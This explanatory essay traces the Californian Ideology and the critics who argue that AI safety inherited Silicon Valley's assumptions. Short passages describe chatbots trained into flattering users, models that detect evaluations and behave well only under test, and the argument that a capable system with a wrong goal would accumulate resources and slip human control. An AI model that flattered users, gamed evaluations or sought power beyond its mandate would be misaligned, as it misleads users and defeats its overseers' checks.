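# Silicon Valley techno-utopianism, the Californian ideology and AI safety

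## Silicon Valley, AI safety and why their relation is disputed

Silicon Valley is the technology region around the southern end of San Francisco Bay in California, though the name now commonly includes San Francisco. AI safety is the research and policy field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. The two overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems, have their headquarters in San Francisco, and several people who warned early about dangerous AI lived and raised money nearby. Critics say the field picked up the Valley's habits of thought, the mix of beliefs that the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron named "the Californian Ideology" in 1995. But many people in AI safety see themselves as telling the Valley to slow down.

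Military money came to Silicon Valley first. After the Second World War, Fred Terman, an electrical engineer who became provost of Stanford University, attracted federal defence funds by building up the university's science and engineering, according to RealClearBooks' *How the Department of Defense Bankrolled Silicon Valley* (2019). Changes to investment and tax law in the 1970s then freed up money for venture capital firms, which buy stakes in risky young companies, according to Hackford's *The Valley and the “Swamp”* (2019). The ideals came from the 1960s counterculture. Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* follows Stewart Brand, whose *Whole Earth Catalog* of 1968 offered both deerskin jackets and Hewlett-Packard calculators. Its readers were young people who had given up on party politics and hoped to remake society through tools and a changed consciousness instead.

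### The main terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard because developers train a modern system instead of writing out its goals. They adjust it repeatedly until it scores well on some measure, which only approximates what they want. Suppose a company wants a helpful chatbot and trains it on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give its answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a chatbot that praises a bad business plan will get more approval than one that points out the plan's flaws. Training therefore pushes the chatbot towards flattery, which the company did not intend.

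Real chatbots do flatter their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, calls the underlying mistake goal misspecification (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026). It occurs when the objective developers set is an imperfect proxy for the one they had in mind.

A separate question is whether the intentions that count should be the developer's, the user's or society's, since these can conflict. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object that the word "alignment" suggests two clearly defined things that only need to be matched. A person's stated wishes may differ from their interests, and there is no agreed way to combine the wishes of a whole population.

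Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them across those tasks. Neither term has an agreed threshold. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, reserve "AGI" for a system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", a higher bar than "most". Two people can therefore agree about what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

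An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the steps of the usual argument that AI poses one. As AI systems become more capable, they will act with more agency, carrying out long sequences of actions towards distant goals without supervision. Those goals are likely to conflict with human wellbeing in some ways, for much the same reason that the chatbot learned to flatter. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to gather money, computers and influence. If people could no longer stop it or take back what it had gathered, they would have lost control, perhaps for good. None of these steps is certain, and people who accept the first may well reject the second.

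### What counts as AI safety

People disagree about what "AI safety" means. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two uses of the term. The broad one, which they call the Safety Conception, covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on biased hiring software or leaked personal data. The narrow one, which they call the Catastrophic Conception, covers research that aims to prevent catastrophe, mostly from future systems more capable than today's. They argue that people in the field often claim to use the broad conception but follow the narrow one in practice.

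Their evidence is a set of definitions and mission statements. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that set much of the early technical agenda, described its subject broadly, as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The US AI Safety Institute also used broad wording. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early and influential research group, justified its work by the danger that an AI system's incentives would "catastrophically conflict" with what people want. In a 2022 guide to the field, the researcher Samuel Bowman used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. Some other authors would define the field by its methods, as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates how likely they are. The two philosophers reject that as well, since it would exclude most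 philosophical and policy work.

How broadly "AI safety" is defined affects who gets grants and whom governments ask for advice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad use, partly because present and future harms often have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, and a field that studies only the bomb-making instructions will miss the connection. They add that, under the narrow use, two teams could run much the same experiment on a present-day model and only the team that framed its result as a lesson about future systems would count as doing AI safety.

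An obvious worry is that a broader field would neglect catastrophe. The two philosophers answer that work on catastrophe would have to compete on its merits as a way of reducing harm, and they suspect it would not come out ahead. This test is less neutral than it sounds, because a funder comparing a harm that investigators can measure today with one that might end everything needs some view of how probable the second is. A funder who put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten would rank the same projects quite differently from the philosophers.

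People still use "AI safety" in both broad and narrow senses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) uses the broad sense, with priorities ranging from child sexual abuse material and chatbots' effects on mental health to loss of control. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses "AI-Safety community" to mean the people concerned with existential threats. The dispute about Silicon Valley concerns this narrower field, which deals with catastrophe and loss of control. Critics rarely extend the charge of Californian utopianism to other safety work, such as auditing loan software.

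### The people in the dispute

The rationalists are a community that formed around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, and the web forum LessWrong. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026) traces them to internet forums of the early 2000s, including a mailing list that Yudkowsky launched in 2001 to discuss superintelligence. The worry about AI is as old as the community, since the mailing list predates LessWrong by years. The rationalists also hoped to correct in themselves the systematic errors in human judgement that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had documented. They relied mainly on Bayesian reasoning, which means holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them as evidence comes in.

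Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Some effective altruists give to global health charities. Others concluded that reducing existential risk does the most good, because so many people may yet be born. Their reasoning relies on longtermism, roughly the view that a person alive in the far future matters as much as a person alive today. This second group has had a large part in AI safety, and Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that effective altruism has heavily influenced the field's direction. Rationalists and effective altruists share members, forums and friends, though many people belong to only one of the two communities.

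The AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many safety researchers and also build the systems those researchers worry about. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of helping to train large models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes his farewell note, in which he wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

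AI ethics researchers study the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers, and ask who holds power over the technology. Many come from critical theory or from science and technology studies, which examines how social forces shape research and machines. When a system has a badly specified goal, they are more likely than safety researchers to ask whose goal it was. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for measuring how the accuracy of commercial gender classification software varied between groups of people, is a prominent critic of the preoccupation with existential risk.

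Ethics researchers object that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is hurting now, and that it flatters the companies by making their products sound powerful. Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss the danger without sound arguments, and that fixing present systems will matter little if people lose control of later ones.

Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields, so those links depend on a few people. However, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had keywords from both fields in their work, which suggests that the two overlap considerably. The study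 also leaves out preprints, and much of the argument in AI safety happens in preprints and on web forums.

Bristow and colleagues go further and call the picture of two camps a caricature. They point out that people in both camps doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same regulations. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how likely it is that someone will be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. Safety researchers generally think this will eventually happen if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers generally think the chance of it in the foreseeable future is negligible. This difference leads to quarrels over funding, urgency and good faith, but the two groups also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to add up everyone's interests, including those of future people, while ethics researchers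 attend first to those who are worst off.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

These arguments were once about machines that did not exist. Bengio and colleagues estimate that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026. Casper and colleagues reported in July that revenue from the most advanced models had grown more than fivefold in a year, and that investment in AI during 2026 was on course to exceed the annual GDP of one of the world's thirty largest economies. Companies and hobbyists now use AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Models outscore experts with doctorates on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons. People using the newest models have found more than ten times as many security holes in some critical software as they did before.

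AI systems have also become harder to check. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them. The leading developers now use AI to oversee other AI within their companies, including in safety evaluations. Casper and colleagues warn that human staff may struggle to understand this oversight.

The assumptions of the people who build AI affect everyone, because a fairly small number of people decide how fast to develop these systems, which tests are good enough and when to release. If they assume that AGI will come whatever anyone does, they will see little point in waiting. If they assume that engineers can fix all their own mistakes, they will look for a technical solution before a legal one. Their critics also make assumptions, above all about how far the technology can go, and a critic who is wrong about that could persuade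 governments not to take precautions they need.

The dispute over whether AI safety corrects Silicon Valley's outlook or is a version of it has also spread beyond academia. In November 2026 the British journalist Matthew d'Ancona attacked Anthropic for its "pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse", arguing in *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) that its trillion-dollar stock-market flotation and the speed of the technology bring that apocalypse closer. Two months earlier, an X account linked to the US Department of War had declared that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) opens with this post. D'Ancona objects that AI safety people behave too much like the rest of the industry, while the post presents effective altruism, which helped to build AI safety, as something alien that the country must keep out.

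## The Californian ideology: what the 1995 essay claimed and how it has held up

The Californian ideology is a mix of free-market economics, countercultural individualism and technological determinism that spread from the West Coast of the United States in the 1990s. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Barbrook and Cameron (1995) named the ideology in their essay *The Californian Ideology*, where they called it an "emerging global orthodoxy" and set out to discredit it. They were then starting a master's degree in digital media at the University of Westminster in London. Their main target was Wired, a San Francisco magazine whose free-market view of the internet was catching on among English readers.

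*The Californian Ideology* has two main versions. Mute, a London arts and politics magazine, published the shorter one on 1 September 1995. The journal Science as Culture published the longer one in 1996, though it was already circulating on the mailing list nettime in December 1995. For the longer version, Barbrook and Cameron added a history of the hippies, credited amateur programmers alongside the state, and wrote more about Californians who hoped to turn themselves into machines. Some facts also changed, such as the figure for the British government's grant for Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a nineteenth-century mechanical calculator, which went from £517,470 in Mute to £17,470 in the longer version.

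### The argument

Barbrook and Cameron began with a group of workers they called the "virtual class", a term from the theorists Arthur Kroker and Michael Weinstein. These were programmers, engineers, game developers and other skilled people whom technology and media companies could not replace with machines or put on an assembly line. Managers hired them on fixed-term contracts instead. They were well paid and largely chose when and where they worked, but had no guarantee of another contract. They therefore depended on the market and resented anyone in authority who told them what to do.

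The ideology suited such people because it joined two political traditions that had been enemies. On 15 May 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against hippies who had occupied People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 other people needed hospital treatment. The protesters belonged to the New Left, which campaigned against war, racism and the conformity of office life. Reagan's side, the New Right, wanted unrestrained private enterprise. Less than thirty years later, Barbrook and Cameron wrote, people from both sides shared an ideology.

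The left and the right had both learned from Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian media theorist who predicted that electronic media would break the power of big business and big government. On the left, Howard Rheingold, who wrote about online communities, expected an "electronic agora" that would do away with corporate capitalism, where people would speak freely and give information away. On the right, the Republican politician Newt Gingrich and the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler expected an electronic marketplace that would perfect capitalism by replacing monopoly with competition and letting anyone become an entrepreneur.

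Technological determinism let people believe in both kinds of freedom, because if technology brings freedom by itself, nobody has to choose between them or fight anyone for either. Hostility to the state also helped, since the left blamed the government for funding weapons and the right blamed it for meddling in markets.

Determinism also made politics look pointless. Kevin Kelly, Wired's executive editor, treated the invisible hand of the market and Darwinian evolution as the same thing. On that view, a government that interferes with the market defies nature and only hurts itself. Barbrook and Cameron's most serious charge was that the ideologues could now declare debates about the future "meaningless", because they treated free markets as a law of nature rather than a policy voters could reject.

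"The Californian Ideology" argues partly from history. The federal government paid for almost all of the internet's development during its first twenty years. IBM started building programmable digital computers only after the Defense Department asked it to during the Korean War. Public money built California's irrigation systems, highways and universities, and when Japanese companies threatened the American chip industry, California's libertarian entrepreneurs joined a state-sponsored cartel. The essay's example of Babbage's grant for the Difference Engine is weaker, because he never finished the machine and so the grant shows little about what subsidies achieve. But the role of defence money is well documented, from Fred Terman's Stanford onwards. This history shows that entrepreneurs did not build the industry alone. It doesn't settle how much the state should do next, because a government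 that is good at funding a young technology may still be bad at running a mature one.

Barbrook and Cameron also attacked the phrase "Jeffersonian democracy", which Wired and its contributors used for the free society they expected online. Thomas Jefferson wrote the Declaration of Independence and owned nearly 200 people. At Monticello, his house in Virginia, he installed a dumb waiter that brought food up from the kitchen and spared him some contact with the slaves who worked there. Barbrook and Cameron used the comparison to expose hypocrisy and to argue that the virtual class also relied on people it preferred not to see: the workers in unhealthy chip factories, the gardeners and the nannies. Meanwhile, telephone companies were neglecting poor districts, whose residents might never get online.

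Readers disliked this part most. According to Wikipedia's *The Californian Ideology*, Gary Kamiya of the online magazine Salon accepted the essay's main points but rejected its claim about racism. He had some reason to, because although Barbrook and Cameron showed that rich Californians depended on badly paid labour, the same is true of rich people in many places. They did less to show that enthusiasm for the internet had anything to do with that dependence.

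### Minitel as the alternative

Barbrook and Cameron pointed to France to show that there was another way to build a network. Its national telephone company launched an online service called Minitel in 1981 and gave the terminals away. Once enough households had one, businesses and community groups began to offer services. In his introduction to Barbrook and Cameron's *The Internet Revolution* (2015), Barbrook recalls seeing Minitel in Paris in 1984, when French subscribers were already chatting, flirting, arguing about politics and shopping online. He went to the opening of London's first internet café ten years later.

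Minitel refutes the claim that only a free market can bring a computer network to ordinary people. It is less clear whether the state could have kept it going. Its terminals were simple and slow, and the internet, which ran on increasingly powerful personal computers, overtook it. In *Polemic Becomes Canon*, Schneider (2023) asked Barbrook whether a government network was still the right path. Barbrook said that a European Minitel could have led somewhere different, but conceded that it would have been very hard to get the national telephone monopolies to cooperate. Even in 1995, he and Cameron had asked for a mixture of state intervention, private business and do-it-yourself culture.

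Other alternatives have had mixed results. In *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023) find that the European Union's privacy law has been influential around the world but has supplemented the Californian model without replacing it. Technology companies owned by their workers or users have stayed small compared with those backed by venture capital. Hepp and colleagues think China has contained the ideology most effectively, by keeping American platforms out and disciplining its own technology giants. China's example shows that a strong state can shape a thriving internet economy, though Barbrook and Cameron had hoped for a democratic state.

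### The Extropians and the loyal slave

Discussions of the essay often leave out its two passages on artificial intelligence. One concerns the Extropians, a Californian group who hoped to overcome ageing and the limits of the body through technology. Some of them later took part in early discussions of AI risk. The version in Mute mentions them only as a "cult" whose ideas European artists and academics were copying. In the longer version, Barbrook and Cameron describe them as people who, encouraged by supposed advances in AI and medicine, dream of leaving their bodies and becoming living machines. Unlike the hippies, who had seen self-development as part of everyone's liberation, the Extropians, on this account, expected their social privilege to win them immortality.

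The other passage is about why anyone would want AI. Barbrook and Cameron wrote that rich white Californians depend on darker-skinned workers and fear that these workers will one day rebel. If human slaves are unreliable, they argued, someone will have to invent mechanical ones. They therefore read the search for AI as a wish for the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, which they called "a strong and loyal slave".

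This account of motives is speculative. The essay's only source for it is Isaac Asimov's robot fiction, and much of the early research on AI took place outside California, in Massachusetts and Pittsburgh. The essay also makes the economic claim that machines can store or amplify labour but can never remove the need for people to invent, build and maintain them. That claim looked safer in 1995 than it does now. Writing code is a large part of inventing and maintaining machines, and *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (Schneider, 2025) notes that AI has begun to threaten technology workers' jobs by doing it.

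Barbrook and Cameron never asked whether the mechanical slave would be loyal, whereas people who work on alignment start from the worry that it would not be. A critic could reply that alignment is still an attempt to secure an obedient servant, and that the old question of who gives the orders remains.

### Related ideas

Critics often use "Californian ideology" and "cyberlibertarianism" as if they meant the same thing. Cyberlibertarianism is the view that digital technology frees individuals best when governments leave it alone. The political theorist Langdon Winner described it in 1997 as a blend of enthusiasm for electronic life and right-wing libertarian ideas about freedom and markets. In *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), David Golumbia applied the term more widely, arguing that many people who reject right-wing politics still spread the doctrine whenever they insist that governments leave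 the internet alone. Someone can hold cyberlibertarian views without having a countercultural past or believing that the outcome is inevitable. A campaigner might hold them, for example, while fearing that the government will succeed in controlling the internet.

The Californian ideology belongs to one time and place. Barbrook told Schneider that he and Cameron took their title from *The German Ideology* by Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, who meant that a certain kind of politics could only have appeared in the Germany of the 1840s, not that all Germans thought alike. In the same way, he said, nobody could imagine Boston's old elite inventing the mixture of hippie culture and free-market economics.

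Techno-utopianism, the belief that technology can bring about a radically better society, is broader than both and does not require a free market. Barbrook and Cameron could fairly be called techno-utopians themselves. They ended the Mute version by looking forward to the "Promethean opportunities" of digital media, and Barbrook still calls, half-jokingly, for "cybernetic communism". In the longer version they wrote that competition would force every major industrial economy to connect its people to the network, which is close to the determinism they were attacking.

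Paulina Borsook, a contributor to Wired, wrote about the same people from closer up. Wired's book publisher, HardWired, planned to publish one of her books, but the contract collapsed in 1996, soon after she gave an interview about the magazine. Her *Cyberselfish* (2000) is a hostile portrait of libertarianism in the technology industry, but she also thought the cyberlibertarians had plenty to say worth hearing, as Hudson pointed out in *What Kind of Libertarian?* (1996).

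Fred Turner's history *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* traces Wired's outlook to the circle around the *Whole Earth Catalog*, rather than to the merger of New Left and New Right that Barbrook and Cameron described. Barbrook now accepts this. He told Schneider that Wired's editors came out of a group "that was never on the left", and that the catalogue ignored the Vietnam War and trade unions. If so, these hippies had fewer left-wing commitments to abandon than the essay implied.

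### The replies

Hepp and colleagues count seven early responses to the essay. The angriest came from Louis Rossetto, Wired's co-founder and editor, who called it a "Marxist/Fabian kneejerk" and accused Barbrook and Cameron of not understanding how technology spreads. He argued that wealthy people buy new devices early at high prices, which leads to devices everyone can afford. Barbrook's own memories partly support this. He recalls that British Telecom had little interest in bringing computer networks to the public in the early 1990s, and that English people got online because computers and modems became cheaper. Minitel is the counterexample, since French households did not have to wait for wealthy people to buy it first.

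In his interview with Hudson, Rossetto also insisted that Wired only reported on a revolution already under way, and that blaming the magazine was like blaming the "weatherperson for the weather". He said that state power was "impotent" and that the left should "stop fighting the inevitable". These remarks are a very clear example of the determinism that Barbrook and Cameron described. Rossetto was sure that top-down control could not work on the internet, which had 500,000 websites and no one in charge. The sceptics' view has held up better on this point. According to Uluorta and Quill's *The Californian Ideology Revisited* (2022), the electronic agora became largely unregulated social media, and the electronic marketplace became an economy of platforms and surveillance.

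The other replies were less predictable. Jeffrey Kaplan, a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, denied that faith in technology had ever defined the movement and found the essay naive about technology. The Italian theorist Franco Berardi rejected the essay's appeal to European state intervention because Europe had fallen so far behind. Celia Pearce, a game designer who counted herself a member of the virtual class, broadly accepted the essay's diagnosis but said it missed the personal risks that members of this class took and how much they taught one another.

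Kevin Kelly later partly accepted the term. He wrote in *The California Ideology* that he had once thought it described something imaginary, but had come to believe that a distinctive mixture of venture capital, start-up fever and new-age culture really was centred in California. He described this mixture without embarrassment as something that had shaped him.

### Barbrook's second thoughts

Barbrook says he and Cameron wrote the essay as a manifesto for their degree course. They relied on books, the internet and copies of Wired, and did no field research in the Bay Area. The essay is therefore better evidence of the views published in Wired than of what engineers believed. When Schneider asked whether they had got anything wrong, Barbrook said he did not think so, though they had left implicit how far the collapse of the Soviet Union made American capitalism look like the only option.

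Barbrook doubts that ideas of this kind cause very much. He thinks economic conditions produce an ideology, which then helps to keep people obedient, and he gives his own course as an example. During the dot-com boom, companies lured away his students with enormous salaries, despite what they had learned about the follies of Wired. *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, an academic chapter on computer culture, puts more emphasis on culture, arguing that economics alone cannot explain why faith in markets came to feel exciting. The disagreement affects any claim that AI safety inherited Silicon Valley's ideas. If Barbrook is right, a shared belief may show only that two groups work in similar conditions and depend on the same money.

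### An industry that wants the state

A newer objection is that the industry no longer fits the 1995 essay's description. *Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, published in American Affairs in the summer of 2025, is written from the standpoint of someone who identifies with the industry. It relies on a 2017 study of technology founders and executives by David Broockman, Greg Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra. Only 24% of them wanted a hands-off government, compared with 44% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans among the public. They supported immigration, universal health care and higher taxes on the rich, but 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers. The article concludes that the industry wants a capable government, and that it has moved from Jefferson's suspicion of central power towards Alexander Hamilton's belief in a strong national state.

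The survey is evidence against a uniformly libertarian industry, and stronger evidence against Barbrook and Cameron's claim in Mute that high-tech companies were an integral part of a "racist Republican coalition". It cannot show what Wired's readers thought in 1995. The article also cites Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency as a sign of engagement with public institutions, which is odd because Musk was trying to shrink them. Founders who want public spending but fewer rules resemble the entrepreneurs in the essay, who took defence contracts and joined a chip cartel while praising the free market.

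Schneider's 2025 reassessment reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks the ideology seemed to retreat during Donald Trump's first term, when technology workers walked out, formed unions and forced employers to drop some military and immigration contracts. By 2025 the companies had dismissed many of the staff who dealt with abuse on their platforms and had embraced military work, citing competition with China. Schneider's strongest evidence comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who told the New York Times that the Californian ideology was "real and correct". Andreessen was praising the Valley's traditional outlook and need not have accepted every part of the 1995 definition, but leading members of a group rarely adopt a name invented by its critics.

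### What still fits in 2026

Of the traits the essay described, determinism has lasted best. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" describes markets and innovation as a machine that spirals upward without end. The founders in the 2017 study were nearly twice as likely as the public to think all change is good in the long run, and nearly three times as likely to see no inherent conflict between citizens, companies and government. People who see no such conflict have little reason to want political debate, which was Barbrook and Cameron's complaint. Dependence on the state has lasted too. Barbrook cites the 2023 rescue of Silicon Valley Bank, when investors who disliked taxes and regulation urgently needed public help.

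The essay's claim of hostility to government has held up much less well, at least as a description of what companies say, because they now openly seek military contracts. The virtual class has also changed. Barbrook remarks that making apps has become just another job, and Schneider describes technology workers who have lost much of their power to resist. Little of the counterculture remains in an industry that sells to armies, though Schneider warns that the ideology has always been easy to disguise as countercultural.

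AI is a difficult case for the original definition. In an interview, Barbrook names it as a new area where the ideology is reproducing itself among hippie anarchists and would-be entrepreneurs. But he also says self-driving cars are about as far from the Californian ideology as one can get, because they need so much computing power that only a big corporate project can build them. The most advanced AI models also need a great deal of computing power. The mood has changed since the essay, too. Barbrook and Cameron described a faith that everybody would end up "both hip and rich", and nobody in their essay fears that the technology might succeed and be disastrous. Schneider writes that AI companies in 2025 were promising either paradise or cataclysm.

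## The argument that AI safety is a product of Silicon Valley culture

Critics who say that AI safety inherited its ideas from Silicon Valley can mean three things, and they rarely say which. They may mean that the ideas historically came from the Valley. They may mean that safety researchers and the Valley's entrepreneurs share an assumption, wherever each group got it. Or they may mean that the researchers' arguments depend on some Silicon Valley belief being true.

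To establish that AI safety descends from Silicon Valley culture, historians would need dated writings, letters or funding records showing that the people who first worried about AI got the idea from the Valley, and that nobody elsewhere had reached it earlier. To establish that the two share a distinctive assumption, a critic would need to compare them with other groups. Safety researchers mostly expect technology to keep advancing, but so do many people with no connection to Silicon Valley. The critic therefore has to find a belief that is common among both safety researchers and Silicon Valley entrepreneurs but unusual among everyone else.

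One can test whether an argument depends on a belief by removing the belief and checking whether the conclusion still follows. For example, someone might argue that careful people should build AGI first because it is coming whatever anyone does. Without the belief in inevitability, that conclusion doesn't follow, because careful people could try to stop everyone from building it. But the argument that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal might escape human control still holds, because it doesn't assume that anyone had to build the system.

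The link to Silicon Valley culture bears directly on whether AI is dangerous only if the arguments for the danger depend on that culture's assumptions, since a belief with an embarrassing history may still be true. The history matters in a weaker way, because most people cannot judge the technical arguments themselves and have to rely partly on the people who make them. They would have less reason to rely on people who had merely absorbed the worry from their surroundings.

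### Ted Chiang and the Valley's self-portrait

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made an early version of this argument in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, published by BuzzFeed News in December 2017. He began with a story Elon Musk had told that year about a strawberry-picking AI that keeps redesigning itself to pick more strawberries, until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought the AI's behaviour sounded like that of a technology start-up.

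He argued that the imagined AI behaves as Silicon Valley companies do, growing as fast as it can, crushing its rivals and accepting no outside control. Nothing about superintelligence requires this, he wrote, because the idea is so vague that one could just as well picture a kindly genie or a mathematician who only proves theorems. He concluded that the behavior must come from the people who imagined it. In his view, billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that was their own attitude, and Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

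Chiang did not accuse the people warning about AI of lying. He reasoned that if the warnings were a trick to distract people from what companies do with their data, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook would be giving the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg was relaxed about AI.

The likeness is real, and some of Chiang's examples are damning. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. His argument is weakest where he treats every picture of superintelligence as equally reasonable. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, so it too would have a reason to take whatever it could get. This reasoning may be wrong, but anyone can assess it without considering Musk's character.

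Chiang also found it odd that an AI clever enough to outwit humanity would never stop to ask whether its plan was a good one. His own answer was that corporations also act without such reflection, even though the people in them are capable of it, because the market does not reward it. If he is right, something can be highly capable and still pursue a foolish goal, which is what safety researchers fear in a machine.

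### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger, answered Chiang in a 2018 Slate Star Codex post, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted Chiang's comparison, noting that evolution favours whatever reproduces, markets favour whatever makes money and elections favour whoever wins votes. Each process pushes hard towards one result regardless of what else people value, and a superintelligence might do the same. But he argued that this likeness is no evidence that superintelligence is imaginary, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars is no evidence that engineers will never build a fusion plant.

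Alexander also distrusted the argument's psychology. He wrote that amateur therapists who are too quick to suspect projection miss real trouble, as when a patient says that her husband hates their children and the husband turns out to be abusing them. Similar psychological explanations can be invented for any subject. One could say that Einstein imagined stars that swallow everything around them because he was a superstar whose field absorbed university money. Many Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming, and some people in Hollywood behave terribly, but neither fact affects whether carbon dioxide warms the planet.

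He added that the worry began outside Silicon Valley, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and with Yudkowsky, who he thought was then living in Chicago. That would be evidence against the claim that AI safety grew out of Silicon Valley culture, but the two could still share an assumption, because two groups can reach the same belief separately.

Several readers commented under the post that Alexander had missed the point. They thought Chiang was writing about capitalism and used Musk's fears to show that people who can see the danger in a runaway machine ought to see it in their own companies. Salon (2017) had similarly described the essay as asking whether predatory capitalism might destroy life on Earth. This reading fits most of what Chiang wrote, including his remedy that companies should behave better.

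Alexander's objection does hold against part of Chiang's essay, where Chiang wrote that the doomsayers' fears need not reflect a real threat and that the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon worried him far more. But Alexander's post gave hardly any positive argument that AI is dangerous, as one of his readers complained, so someone who began the exchange undecided had little reason to change their mind.

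### Evgeny Morozov and "A.G.I.-ism"

Evgeny Morozov's essay *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) focused on the Valley's economics rather than its psychology. The New York Times published it weeks after more than 350 executives, researchers and academics signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Morozov uses "A.G.I.-ism" for the belief that AGI is inevitable and, once safe, good for everyone. He thinks this belief comes from neoliberalism, particularly Margaret Thatcher's doctrine that there is no alternative to the market, though its believers have not noticed. He finds the same three biases in both: that private companies do better than public bodies, that adapting to the world is better than changing it, and that efficiency matters more than social concerns. He argues that the real risks are political and that controlling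 AGI would not remove them, because even an AGI that obeyed its makers perfectly would have these biases.

Morozov draws his examples from a decade of criticising what he calls solutionism, the habit of treating social problems as technical ones. Uber won over cities with cheap rides subsidised by its investors, then raised prices when the investors wanted a return. People who had come to rely on it instead of buses were stuck with the higher fares. In 2017 a venture in Chicago offered commuters rewards for avoiding the busiest trains, which made a neglected subway easier to bear without improving it. Morozov fears that an AGI brought in to "fix" a university would treat a Renaissance history class with a handful of students as waste.

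One criticism of AI safety is that builders can use the promise of safe AGI to justify continuing, since it suggests that only a technical obstacle keeps AGI from benefiting everyone. Another comes from Morozov, who objects that a proposed "Manhattan Project for A.I. Safety" took it for granted that AGI was coming. Both criticisms are fair, and the first leaves open the old question of whose orders an obedient AGI would follow.

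But A.G.I.-ism does not describe many of the people who fear AI. Morozov's evidence comes mostly from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and partly from Gates and Marc Andreessen. Andreessen opposes AI safety and named "existential risk" among the enemies of progress, as the journalist Garrison Lovely notes in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Morozov himself mentions an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month halt to the development of advanced AI, and people who ask for a halt evidently think there is an alternative. So some people in the field share the companies' belief in inevitability, while others reject it.

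The fear of losing control of AI does not depend on faith in markets, because a government laboratory could lose control of a system too. Morozov left open whether AGI would prove an existential threat, but he thought the ideology was already doing damage.

### The warnings as a source of power

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a harsher accusation in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in December 2025. He notes that the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems, and argues that they benefit from giving them. If a godlike machine is coming and only a few experts can restrain it, the public cannot do without those experts, ordinary measures of business success look petty, and democratic debate looks like a luxury. Like the ethics researchers, he complains that these warnings distract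 from present harms, such as software that already times and dismisses warehouse workers. He concludes that the prophecy of superintelligence is mainly "a strategy for power".

O'Sullivan's chief example is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board fired Altman, citing a lack of candour. Employees the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its main funder, offered to hire them all. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. He infers that the whole affair was about profit and never about humanity.

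The episode is good evidence of who holds power at OpenAI but weaker evidence that the warnings were insincere. One of the directors who lost was Helen Toner, an AI governance researcher with ties to effective altruism. Altman had tried to remove her after she co-wrote a paper he considered critical of OpenAI. According to Lovely, later reporting suggested that the directors acted because they distrusted Altman rather than out of any immediate worry about safety.

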